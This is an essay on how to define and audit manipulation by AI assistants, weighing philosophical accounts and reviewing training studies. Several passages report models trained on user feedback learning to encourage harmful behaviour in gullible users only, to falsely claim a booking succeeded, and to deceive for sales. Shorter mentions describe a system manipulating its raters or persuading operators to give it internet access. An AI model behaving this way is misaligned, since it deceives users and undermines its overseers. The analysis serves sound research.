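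Noggle originally excluded cases like the officer's, where the manipulator changes the target's circumstances, as more like herding cattle than riding a horse. Cohen considers this exclusion unacceptable now that so much of the debate concerns the design of people's choices. It would exempt much of what an AI system can do when it controls the cancellation page as well as the conversation.

Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, applied the disjunctive approach to AI systems that communicate in language. On their definition, a system's communication is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of these reasons:

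- it bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person was under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not doing what it said.

The definition doesn't require any intention to manipulate. The condition about benefit partly serves the purpose of an intention requirement, because developers can often check whether the person's response served the goal they gave the system, for example by earning it a higher reward. This separates manipulation that the goal encourages from accidental error, a distinction the objective version of the trickery account needed. If a chatbot is trained to increase sales, it benefits when customers believe its exaggerations, but a chatbot that repeats outdated medical advice usually gains nothing from the mistake. The condition excludes much less when developers train a system on user approval, since almost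 any reply that pleases people then benefits it.

Benefit to the system is also different from harm to the user. Kenton and colleagues discuss Barnhill's self-interest clause, but their own definition has no such clause. They accept that their definition therefore covers graphic smoking warnings, and perhaps sad stories, plot twists and jokes that depend on a brief false belief, although clearly labelling something as entertainment might exclude some of these.

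Kenton and colleagues cover so much behaviour for safety's sake, because they would rather know about all of it, even when it helps the person. They particularly worry that a system might manipulate the people who rate its answers into giving it better ratings, or talk a human gatekeeper into giving it access to the internet. Overlooking either would be far worse than investigating a joke. This is a good argument for monitoring widely but a poor one for prohibiting whatever the monitoring finds. They don't use it to argue for prohibition, since they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong.

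Klenk objects to disjunctive definitions on several grounds:

- They can inherit the false positives of every part, including those of "bypassing reason".
- They don't explain what the different forms of manipulation have in common.
- They make "designed for non-manipulation" uninformative, because a measure such as a disclaimer works against only some kinds, and designers would always have to specify which.
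- They make a uniform response harder, because influences that are manipulative for different reasons call for different ethical and regulatory responses.

The first objection is serious for anyone who wants to base a ban on the definition. Klenk mentions one reply, which is to treat the parts as family resemblances, so that no single one is enough. That reduces the false positives, but a designer would then need to know how many are enough. The last two objections are less troubling, since deceptive and pressuring chatbots probably do need different fixes, and engineers would benefit from knowing which fault a chatbot has. Klenk proposes the indifference account instead, and looks for a common factor in why the influencer chose a method.

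### One kind of mistake, or no definition at all

Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) treats manipulation as influence that works by getting the target to make a mistake, a view the encyclopedia calls the Mistake Account. This covers both trickery and manipulative pressure. Trickery gets people to adopt a faulty mental state, while manipulative pressure gets them to act *akratically*, which means choosing against their own better judgement through weakness of will.

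Suppose a user has decided to cancel a subscription and still thinks cancelling is best, but keeps it for another year because one more round of pleading feels unbearable. They pay a year's fees to avoid a minute of discomfort. As Cohen explains the account, this disproportion makes the pressure manipulative. If refusing would be so bad that giving in is the best choice, the person who gives in hasn't made a mistake, and the pressure isn't manipulative.

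In Cohen's main counterexample, one parent doesn't want to go on a family camping trip. While they are discussing it, the other parent asks the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. The reluctant parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. The reluctant parent wasn't tricked and didn't show weakness of will, but was still cornered. Faden and colleagues' patient may be in the same position, if keeping on good terms with the doctor really is worth taking the drug.

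Noggle could reply that the second parent only rearranged the options, which the 1996 account didn't count as manipulation. But that would also exclude many of the pressure cases that the Mistake Account was supposed to explain. It also doesn't answer another of Cohen's examples. A friend who has trouble making decisions is about to lose a good option. You know that they will choose it eventually and that it is best by their own standards, so you pressure them into the right choice by badgering them until they shout that they'll take it.

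Cohen concludes that manipulation has no definition of the usual kind. He treats it as a cluster concept, whose instances share various features without any one being common to all, in later chapters of the same book, which the encyclopedia summarises. His central metaphor is operating a person like a mechanism. Influence fits the metaphor better the more it gets inside the target's head, exploits psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency, has effects the target doesn't want, and departs from what people expect in the situation. Whether the influencer meant to treat the person this way also matters. Most of these features come in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence.

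The list includes an outcome, the unwanted effects, among features that mostly concern process. Cohen argues that neither process nor outcome can identify manipulation alone, and that requiring both would exclude too much. We need a practical understanding of manipulation before we can tell whether to look at process or outcome. He doesn't count every lie as manipulation. A grumpy man who falsely tells a stranger that he doesn't know the way to the market, just to avoid a conversation, has deceived the stranger but hasn't tried to work on their mind.

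This is probably the most accurate account of how people use the word "manipulation", and the hardest to build into a product. Cohen's features have no fixed weights, so two careful auditors could disagree about the same conversation, yet a company has to decide whether to release its chatbot. The encyclopedia reports two ways around the problem. Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is objectionable. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. A designer could follow either suggestion and set a precise rule for a vague concept, but would then have to justify that rule separately.

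### A chatbot that nags, one that flatters and one that exaggerates

Suppose a language-learning company trains three chatbots to sell its paid plan. The first repeats its offer truthfully and politely after every lesson, even though the user has already said no. The second gives accurate praise for the user's progress just before each offer, because praised users buy more often. The third promises fluency in six months, when most paying users need two years.

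| Account | Nags | Flatters | Exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trickery, by the company's standard | Usually not manipulative | Manipulative if the company wants the praise to count for more in the decision than it thinks it should | Manipulative if the company doesn't believe the promise |
| Trickery, by the facts | Usually not manipulative | Manipulative if the praise gets more weight in the decision than it deserves | Manipulative |
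| Trickery with Barnhill's clause | Usually not manipulative | As above, if such influence is typically or probably bad for the user | Manipulative if such false hopes are typically or probably bad for the user |
| Pressure | Manipulative if the reminders make refusal costly | No pressure, unless the praise stops when the user refuses | No pressure, so the account leaves the case open |
| Rudinow's final version | Manipulative if aimed at a weakness | Manipulative if it plays on a weakness, such as insecurity | Manipulative if deceptive |
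| Kenton and colleagues | Manipulative if the user buys to stop the reminders | Manipulative if the user buys because the praise bypassed deliberation or caused a faulty mental state | Manipulative if the user believes the promise and buys |
| Mistake Account | Manipulative if it works by getting users to give in against their own judgement | Manipulative if it works by getting users to give the praise undue weight | Manipulative if it works by causing a false belief |
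| Cohen's cluster concept | A matter of degree, worse if the reminders exploit a vulnerability | A matter of degree, worse if the chatbot tailors its praise to the user's insecurities | A matter of degree, milder where users expect sales talk |

The accounts are closest to agreement on exaggeration. They differ mainly on the case of a company that believes its own promise, which the developer can avoid by checking the promise against past users' records.

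The two accounts disagree much more about nagging. Suppose a user pays five dollars because a month without reminders is worth five dollars to them. The pressure account counts this as manipulation, but the Mistake Account does not, because the user made a sensible purchase. Another user might pay the same amount while thinking it a waste of money, which the Mistake Account would count as manipulation. The two conversations could be identical, so an auditor would have to ask the users whether they thought the payment was worth it when they made it.

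Flattery is difficult because nothing the chatbot tells the user is false. The encyclopedia treats charm as a problem for trickery accounts, but Noggle's example of Jack and Jill suggests an answer. Jill's worry about her job was also reasonable, and Jack was manipulative because he brought it into a decision where it didn't belong. Similarly, enjoying praise is not a reason to prefer the paid plan, even if good progress may be a reason to continue learning. The company could keep the praise and move the sales offer to another part of the app.

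## Can a process test apply to a system without clear intentions?

Many process tests, including those of Noggle, Renzo, and Susser and colleagues, depend on what the influencer intended. This requirement excludes accidental influence, such as when a very tall person intimidates others without meaning to.

Automated A/B testing shows a drawback of requiring an intention. In an A/B test, a website shows different versions of a page to different visitors and keeps the version that performs best. Klenk mentions tools that run the test and install the winner without human approval. Suppose a manager uses one to reduce cancellations and never looks at the winning page, which hides the cancel button behind three screens of appeals to stay. If a designer had made the same page to wear customers down, most people would call it manipulative, but here nobody had that aim.

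Language models raise the same problem in conversation. Sometimes a process test can use a person's intentions instead of the model's, as when a scammer has a model write phishing emails. But Tarsney describes a political campaign that has a model write individual texts to voters, and no one on the staff knows that some of them are misleading. For such cases, auditors need either a process test based on something they can look for other than intention, or a test of effects.

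### Behaving as if it had an intention

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) divide manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on one definition, but the first three make a usable process test, under which a system manipulates someone when it behaves as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change them. The words "as if" avoid any claim about whether the system has a mind. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for what the system does.

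**Incentive.** A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest finding incentives with a *causal influence diagram*, which shows the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the quantity that training maximises, with arrows for what affects what. If a path runs from the decisions through a user's opinions to the reward, the system has an incentive to change those opinions. Unlike a recommender trained only on the next click, one trained on total clicks over many months has an incentive to change what a user will like later, because a user with more predictable tastes is easier to please.

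The diagram is reliable only if its arrows are correct, and nobody had applied the method to language models when Carroll and colleagues wrote their paper. The method can also miss manipulation that no reward encourages, such as guilt trips that a model copies from novels and internet forums.

An incentive to manipulate may have no effect if training is too short or the system never happens to produce the rewarded behaviour. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. One way to check is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts. For example, if guilt trips stop working on some users, a chatbot that switches to flattery with those users is behaving as if it were pursuing the effect, while one that keeps using guilt trips is probably just imitating. Other definitions they review compare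 an action with its alternatives according to the system's own expectations, but auditors usually cannot extract those expectations from a language model.

Carroll and colleagues also see problems with leaving intent out. During training, a system may try actions more or less at random and hit on one that is covert, harmful and rewarded. If it doesn't do this consistently, calling it manipulative seems too harsh.

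**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. An auditor could ask users, but they are often wrong about how a system works, and some will say yes to almost any question about whether it influenced them. How well users can predict the system's behaviour might be a better measure. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert, so the counterexamples to the hidden-influence view, such as the case of Janice's father, also apply to their view.

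**Harm.** Carroll and colleagues report a proposal to count an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. That requires estimating how the person would have changed without the action and judging which changes are bad. Including harm therefore adds an outcome test to the process test.

The cancellation page has an incentive behind it and something close to intent. If customers learned to click through its pleas to stay, the software would replace them with whatever worked next. This as-if intent belongs to the whole testing process, because the page itself does not adapt. But customers can recognize the pleas, so a test that strictly requires covertness would not classify the page as manipulative.

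### Asking why a method was selected

Klenk's indifference account also does not require an intention, but it does not require the influence to be covert. *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) defines manipulation as influence that is aimed at a goal, where the choice of means is not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target. "Aimed" can refer to a function as well as an intention. For example, a page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of locking customers in, even if nobody at the company intended that.

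Revealing reasons means helping people do what their reasons support *because* they recognise those reasons. Emotion can help people recognise their reasons, so the friend who horrified the drunk driver passes the test if the friend chose that appeal to make him see the danger.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives two conditions for influence that is not manipulative:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
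2. The method, if the influencer uses it, does reveal reasons.

Influence that fails either condition is manipulative. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine can meet both conditions without caring what happens to the people who walk past. A politician who argues well for protecting the environment only because good arguments win votes fails the first condition, because the politician would have used fear if it had worked better.

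A sincere politician could give the same speech, and we couldn't tell the two apart from a transcript, so to apply the account we have to look at how the speaker came to choose those words. For a language model, much of that history is its training. Developers usually train a model to predict text, then to imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*), and then to produce answers that people or other models score highly. An auditor using Klenk's account would want to know what the developers rewarded, who or what scored the answers, and whether an answer that worked without revealing any reasons would have scored just as well.

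Examining how a system was trained is more practical than looking for an intention to trick, because reward functions and training data leave records and the verdict doesn't depend on the developer's sincerity. For example, a company that honestly believes in its supplement may still have rewarded its chatbot only for sales.

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) also argues for starting with the person influenced. It separates manipulative behaviour from *manipulated* behaviour, and argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. On this view, Othello's jealousy would still have been a product of manipulation if Iago had been a robot. An auditor would not need to ask about the robot's mind, but would need a theory of which influences are unjust.

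### Looking only at effects

Tarsney leaves mental states out of the definition of manipulation. A system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Under his test, nobody would have to find out why the software selected the cancellation page, only whether the page leads customers to choices they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

Tarsney allows that intentions could still be useful evidence. He notes that, once we have settled what counts as an intention, a system that intends to deceive might have deceptive effects in a wider range of circumstances than one that doesn't. This would help auditors, who can only measure effects on the users and in the situations they test. If they know what a system's training selected for, they have some idea where else to look.

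### What training for approval has produced

A test of average effects can miss manipulation aimed at a small share of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users wanted encouragement to do things like take drugs, and some rewarded the model for giving it. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable" in this way, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

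Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. However, the model's advice changed when the researchers gave it users who differed only in how gullible they seemed. This is good evidence of as-if intent, because the behaviour depended on which users would reward it.

Attempts to fix the problem sometimes hid it. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the model falsely told users it had booked their trip, which earned better ratings than admitting the error. When the researchers removed from the training data the conversations that a second model judged harmful, the trained model stopped lying but began steering users away from booking.

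The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers, so an auditor can't treat it as proof that the model did or didn't intend to manipulate the user.

These users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad advice. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are.

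More realistic evidence came from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant partly on the heart emojis, or "Love" reactions, that real users attach to its messages. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the assistant in their second week. They fixed the weights on helpfulness and safety rewards at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight on hearts, and tested three versions, each on at least a million prompts from live users.

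| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of selection for effect. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training reinforced farewells, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. The tone also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. None of this resembles encouraging drug use, and the safety reward may be one reason.

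Training for sales and votes can have worse effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In the other two comparisons, one model's disinformation on social media fell.

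Some of the increases were small in absolute terms. In one case, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% of sales pitches while the model won almost no extra sales, so it is hard to argue that misrepresentation increased because it helped the model sell.

Rewarding long conversations would probably be risky too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest was over 50% longer. These are correlations, and talkative users may simply have both longer conversations and more of these messages. But if the messages do prolong conversations, a reward for length would reinforce them even if the developer had not thought of it.

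### What the training objective leaves out

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, suggests that auditors cannot always trace manipulative behaviour to a reward for approval. People often blame sycophancy on *preference training*, which rewards the answers that raters prefer, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence for this as mostly observational.

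*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training, so an auditor who examined only the preference data would have missed most of the problem. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase after fine-tuning came in one model's final stage, which used verifiable rewards instead of human preferences.

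"Human preference" is not a single objective either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared three collections of ratings and found that raters favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly, often where the user was right. But the collections differed sharply when users made invalid moral claims. On a public website where people vote for the better of two answers, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, it lost slightly more often than it won.

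Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a cause outside training. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. The history that matters to Klenk's account therefore includes the example answers, the choice of raters and the information the company gives the model about each user.

### Would a helpful system fail the test?

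Suppose a company trains a maths tutor partly on experts' judgements of whether its explanations are correct and clear, and partly on students' ratings. The tutor explains fractions by dividing a pizza, students understand and rate the explanation highly, and training makes such explanations more common. If the students would have given the same rating to a charming explanation that taught them nothing, their ratings reinforced the pizza explanation because it pleased them. On a strict reading of Klenk's first condition, the tutor is then manipulating its students, even though it teaches them well.

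Training a model to predict text, like training it on ratings, doesn't reward revealing reasons, so every language model might count as manipulative under the account. Klenk acknowledges this risk and agrees that such a result would be unhelpful because it wouldn't distinguish legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

A natural reply is that indifference comes in degrees. The experts' judgements would have eliminated many charming but empty explanations, so the tutor's training was far less indifferent to reasons than training on ratings alone. To accept this, Klenk would have to revise the view in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulation is all-or-nothing and only its wrongness varies. Designers can still use the idea if they set and defend a threshold for indifference.

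The weight on user approval doesn't measure the degree. In Meta's results, a weight of just 0.1 nearly tripled the share of replies containing "bye". How the rewards combine may matter more. Han and colleagues added theirs together, which let hearts make up for lost helpfulness. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply scores highly for helpfulness. This is much closer to Klenk's first condition, because training would reject an unhelpful reply however many hearts it was likely to get.

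A requirement based on helpfulness scores works only if the scores track reasons. Carroll and colleagues note that raters may approve of wrong answers because the answers sound authoritative, and the requirement would let such answers through.

Knowing which training method a company used is also not enough. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes training a model on a mixture of user behaviours chosen partly because they relate to welfare, with checks for reward gaming. The paper acknowledges in its ethics statement that the same method would also work for optimising engagement alone.

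### Evidence that could settle a case

Suppose a subscription company's chatbot often pleads with customers who want to leave, and the company says that it never intended this. Four kinds of evidence would help to decide whether the pleading was selected because it works:

- **Copies trained with different rewards.** The company could train two versions that differ only in whether keeping a customer earns a reward, much as Meta did with hearts. If only the rewarded version pleads, the reward explains the pleading.
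- **Scores for replies that separate reasons from results.** One reply might compare the costs of staying and leaving accurately, while another pleads. If the reward favours pleading even when the comparison would help the customer more, it is indifferent in Klenk's sense. Klenk's own suggestion is similar: compare what the system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons.
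- **The same request from different customers.** If the chatbot pleads only with customers who seem lonely or easily persuaded, it is behaving as if it were pursuing the effect.
- **Tests after each stage of training.** If the pleading was already common before the company rewarded retention, and didn't increase afterwards, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the example answers.

Most of this evidence is available only to the company or to auditors with access to its training. It can also clear the company without settling whether the chatbot is manipulative. Suppose the tests trace the pleading to old customer-service transcripts that somebody included for their polite tone, and show that rewarding retention made no difference. The pleading would then be an accident, which Klenk's account excludes, and if the chatbot pleads with everyone alike, there would be little sign of as-if intent.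 Customers might still keep subscriptions they would have cancelled on reflection, but only a test of effects would count that against the chatbot.

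## What everyday persuasion would a bypass-reason rule wrongly forbid?

Under the simplest process test, an assistant must never bypass its users' reason. But people constantly influence each other without giving reasons, and usually nobody minds, so such a rule risks many false positives. These depend on whether the rule forbids influence that skips deliberation entirely, hidden influence, or any nonrational influence.

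### Appeals to feeling

Suppose a cigarette packet carries a photograph of a diseased lung. The smoker already knows that smoking damages lungs, so the photograph works by making a familiar danger upsetting, not by adding information. It is in plain view and the smoker can deliberate about it, but a rule against nonrational influence would still forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such images, like graphic warnings about texting while driving, are not obviously manipulative even when they tell people nothing new.

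When someone who is trying to quit smoking asks an assistant for help resisting a cigarette, the assistant could describe running out of breath halfway up the stairs. A bypass-reason rule would forbid that description, and the assistant would have to list risks that the user has known about for years.

Moral advice often works through feeling too. If a user asks for help polishing an email that humiliates a junior colleague, the assistant might ask, "How would you feel if your manager sent you this?" The user probably knows that the email will hurt, and the question gets them to imagine being hurt themselves. Appeals to the Golden Rule generally work this way, and according to the encyclopedia, it is hard to believe that they are all manipulative. An assistant that avoided nonrational influence could say only that the email "is likely to cause distress", which the user could easily read without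 imagining that distress.

### Dress and tone

Job candidates wear smart suits to interviews to make a good impression, even though a suit reveals little about what they are like on other days. A rule against hidden influence would probably allow this, because interviewers know that people dress up, but a rule against nonrational influence would forbid it. Cohen thinks forbidding it gets ordinary standards backwards, since turning up in whatever you felt like wearing would be silly and might even be disrespectful.

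An assistant's polite tone, like a person's suit, can influence people without giving them a reason. El-Sayed and colleagues list politeness and praise among the features that can make a model more persuasive, but politeness alone does not meet their definition of manipulation. A rule against all nonrational influence would forbid politeness whenever it made the assistant more persuasive in this way.

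An assistant also can't remove tone from its language, because tone conveys part of the meaning. Cohen gives the example "Go on, do as you said!", which might be a command, a plea or a cynical remark. Listeners rely on the speaker's delivery to tell which. Cohen argues that if this counts as bypassing reason, then all language is manipulation. In written text, "You may want to check that dose" could likewise be a mild suggestion or an urgent warning, and the user needs to know which. An assistant that tried to obey the rule would drop "please" and "I'm sorry to hear that" and sound curt, which also affects people.

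### Testimony and rules of thumb

Taken literally, the rule misses most manipulation, but it can also forbid too much when applied to beliefs. Klenk points out that people often accept what a credible source tells them without consciously deliberating. For example, a user might ask whether to take a tablet with food and believe the assistant's correct answer without deliberating. To obey the rule, the assistant would have to withhold the answer until the user had weighed the evidence. Adding a citation would not help much, because the user would then be trusting the cited page.

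A defender of the rule could reply that the user had already deliberated when deciding that the assistant was reliable. This is sensible, but then what matters is whether the assistant deserves that trust, and a rule against bypassing reason doesn't test for that.

Rules of thumb raise a similar difficulty. A good way to guess which of two foreign cities is larger is to pick the one you have heard of. Psychologists call this the *recognition heuristic*, and Klenk notes that relying on it is rational when recognition goes together with whatever the person wants to know. An assistant might help a hurried shopper by listing familiar laptop makers first, if they are familiar because their laptops last. If they are familiar only because they advertise, the same list would mislead. The list works through the same mental shortcut in both cases, so a rule against bypassing conscious deliberation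 treats them alike. An assistant that followed the rule might hide the brand names and insist on a full comparison, which would be little help to a shopper in a hurry.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that many heuristics are good rules to reason with, and that people can set them aside when they see a better way. Parmer also warns that even when people reason well, designers can rely on them to guide themselves towards the designers' own ends. A shop that knows its customers sensibly trust the first recommendation can sell that position to the highest bidder. This uses the customers' reasoning rather than bypassing it, so a bypass-reason rule wouldn't forbid it.

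### Encouragement and social ease

A friendly pat on the shoulder may help a colleague through a difficult moment without giving them any reason to carry on. Cohen thinks it would be absurd to call this manipulation. A coach who shouts "You can do this!" does much the same thing. A rule against nonrational influence would limit a running app to messages like "You have completed three of five kilometres". That message is accurate and may suit some runners, but others would stop running.

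Encouragement can be false as well as nonrational. Tarsney mentions a teacher who tells a student, "I am confident that you can master this material", without believing it. We usually forgive this in teachers, but an assistant can encourage the student without saying anything false, for example by pointing out that last month's hardest problems now take them two minutes. The bypass rule would forbid the teacher's warmth, though only the false claim of confidence was wrong.

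Warmth also makes it easier for people to deal with each other. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate, overcome psychological barriers and understand each other when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. Cohen counts such influence as manipulation but denies that it is bad. Someone with a narrower definition would say it isn't manipulation at all. Either way, a designer has good reason not to forbid it.

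Cohen's point applies most directly when an assistant helps people communicate with each other. If an assistant avoided all nonrational influence, its draft of a user's apology to a friend might read, "I arrived forty minutes late. This inconvenienced you," and would probably make the friend feel worse.

The argument is weaker when the assistant speaks in its own voice, because the user doesn't have to get along with it as they do with a neighbour. But someone who is too embarrassed to list their debts may manage it after a kind opening sentence. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that rapport with an AI system always carries some risk of deception, because it can suggest feelings that, in their view, such systems cannot have. The assistant can avoid suggesting such feelings by saying "Many people find this hard to face" rather than "I've been so worried about you".

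### When one number has to come first

A rule against hidden influence would forbid an assistant from swaying a patient by citing an operation's 90% survival rate or its 10% mortality rate. But even an assistant that gives both rates has to put one first, and the order could also sway the patient.

A *nudge* is a deliberate but non-coercive change to how people encounter a choice, intended to lead them to a better decision, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Defenders of nudges often argue that choosing what goes at eye level can't be manipulative, because something has to go there.

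The encyclopedia's subway passenger, who bumps a rival out of the door, has no such excuse. Likewise, if a private clinic's assistant puts survival first to sell more operations, the clinic can't defend this by saying that something had to come first.

The case doesn't show that every deliberate choice of frame is wrong. If the passenger had deliberately bumped a stranger clear of the closing door, nobody would have complained. The aim and the effect on the other person matter, but the crowding doesn't determine whether the bump was acceptable.

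*Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* offers a better defence. Levy argues that well-designed nudges don't bypass reasoning because they give people reasons. People tend to treat a frame or a default as a recommendation from whoever chose it, and it is often rational to follow recommendations. One of Levy's examples is an experiment with lung specialists. When researchers described a patient and asked whether to order a CT scan, 54% ordered one. When other specialists learned that the scan had already been ordered but not yet performed, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias, but Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

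On this account, a surgeon who quotes the survival rate is implicitly recommending the operation. An auditor could then ask whether the surgeon would make that recommendation openly and has good grounds for it. The clinic's assistant would fail this test if it chose the frame to increase sales. Levy accepts that bad frames and defaults undermine people's autonomy by giving them bad reasons, much as lies do. Many nudges therefore don't bypass reason on this account, but they can still be manipulative.

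It also suggests that randomizing the order would not make framing harmless. Candidates at the top of a ballot gain a small advantage even when officials draw the order by lot. Levy suggests this is probably because voters read the order as a recommendation, even though nobody made one. An assistant with no view about the operation could give both figures and say that it isn't recommending either choice.

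A patient's consent to an operation may still be valid even if the surgeon should have described the operation differently. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* argues that framing effects do not generally make consent invalid. A designer can therefore restrict how an assistant frames choices without implying that users' decisions are invalid whenever the wording influenced them.

Levy has also defended a narrower group of nudges, "nudges to reason", which *Nudges in a post-truth world* (Levy, 2017) defines as those that change minds by making people more responsive to genuine evidence. For example, an assistant might show a farmer who distrusts environmental groups the same climate findings from a farmers' association. Critics could object that the evidence should persuade the farmer, not its source. The philosopher Geoff Keeling argued that such nudges fail to respect autonomy. In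 *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) replied that at most they may threaten it when people use them in certain ways and circumstances.

One of Cohen's examples suggests what those circumstances might be. Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice, which he plans to follow himself. He knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm so that she won't reject the advice. This makes Rachel more responsive to a good reason, but Cohen considers it manipulative. Michael's tactic would fail as soon as he explained it, whereas the farmer could learn why the assistant chose the farmers' association and still find the evidence convincing. The example also shows that a flat, neutral voice can be manipulative, so an assistant that removed all feeling from its replies could still be accused of manipulation.

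### Can exceptions save the rule?

The most natural way to fix the rule is to count fitting emotions as responses to reasons. The rule would then allow the lung photograph and the question about the cruel email. El-Sayed and colleagues likewise hold that thinking rationally includes taking relevant emotional information into account.

Noggle turns this into a practical test of whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the other person's decision-making. Cohen finds the test especially useful for judging influence that isn't an argument. The honest encouragement passes this test too, although it would fail the bypass rule.

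The political theorist Keith Dowding would forbid people to appeal to emotions they don't share, according to the encyclopedia's summary of his conditions for democratic persuasion. This makes sense for politicians, who shouldn't spread alarm they don't feel. But if an AI assistant has no emotions, the condition would forbid it to alarm someone who smells gas. A standard for AI has to depend on whether the emotion fits the user's situation, whatever the speaker feels.

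The repair also doesn't cover every harmless case. A correct answer about a tablet may involve no emotion, and an interviewer's good impression of a suit is hard to call fitting or unfitting. Testimony and rules of thumb would need separate exceptions based on how reliable they are.

Influence that the person asked for may be another exception. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people willingly seek persuasion in coaching, weight management and learning new skills. Some even arrange to mislead themselves. In one of Cohen's examples, a person sets the alarm clock ten minutes fast to get out of bed. If a user asks an assistant to show every deadline a day early, agreeing seems harmless.

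But a request to be influenced doesn't permit every kind of influence. Someone who asks a fitness coach to push them harder hasn't agreed to body shaming, which El-Sayed and colleagues give as an example of how a coach can mix manipulation with sound health advice. They also haven't agreed to let the coach use enthusiasm to sell them supplements. And most everyday influence is unrequested, as when a candidate wears a suit to an interview or someone apologizes warmly to a friend.

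A defender of the rule could instead accept that all these influences are slightly wrong but say that their benefits usually outweigh this. The assistant could then encourage a runner, but it would still have a moral reason to report only the distance whenever that worked equally well. A person who smiled at a clerk to get better service would also need an excuse. The encyclopedia reports Sarah Buss's argument that even romantic love often involves a good deal of behaviour that we could call manipulation, much of it valuable. Cohen argues that it is implausible to regard something so indispensable to a good human life as bad in itself.

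The rule could merely presume that bypassing reason is wrong, and that presumption could sometimes fail completely, so that a smile would need no justification. This gives better results, but the designer then has to work out when the presumption fails, and the idea of bypassing reason doesn't help with that.

### A stricter standard for AI

A rule that would be absurd for people may still be right for AI. Tarsney observes that we tolerate a lot of mild deception from each other. For example, a lawyer claims to be confident of a client's innocence, or a carmaker advertises a safety award without mentioning that a rival won one from a more credible organisation. Such deception does limited damage because we expect it and allow for it, and because people are too similar in ability for anyone to exploit it very far.

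AI systems weaken both protections because they can persuade so often and potentially so skillfully. Tarsney warns that competing campaigns may not cancel each other out, since one party could get a better system a few months before the other. People may also come to trust assistants as completely as Tarsney trusts navigation apps, which could easily send a driver past particular restaurants. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply and persuade in steps too small to notice, while no human reviews most of its conversations.

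Strict rules may also be less burdensome when they apply to AI. Tarsney quotes an argument by Evans and colleagues that AI systems might consistently meet higher standards than people, that protecting their right to lie may matter less, and that monitoring them could be much cheaper. Banning people from smiling at clerks would be oppressive, but we need not have the same concern about restricting an AI assistant's charm.

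These are good reasons to accept more false positives to prevent serious manipulation. But the rule mainly harms the users who lose useful warnings and encouragement, and scale increases that harm too, because one restriction affects every conversation. As an assistant becomes more reliable, it also breaks the literal version of the rule more often, because people trust it more and accept more of its answers without checking them.

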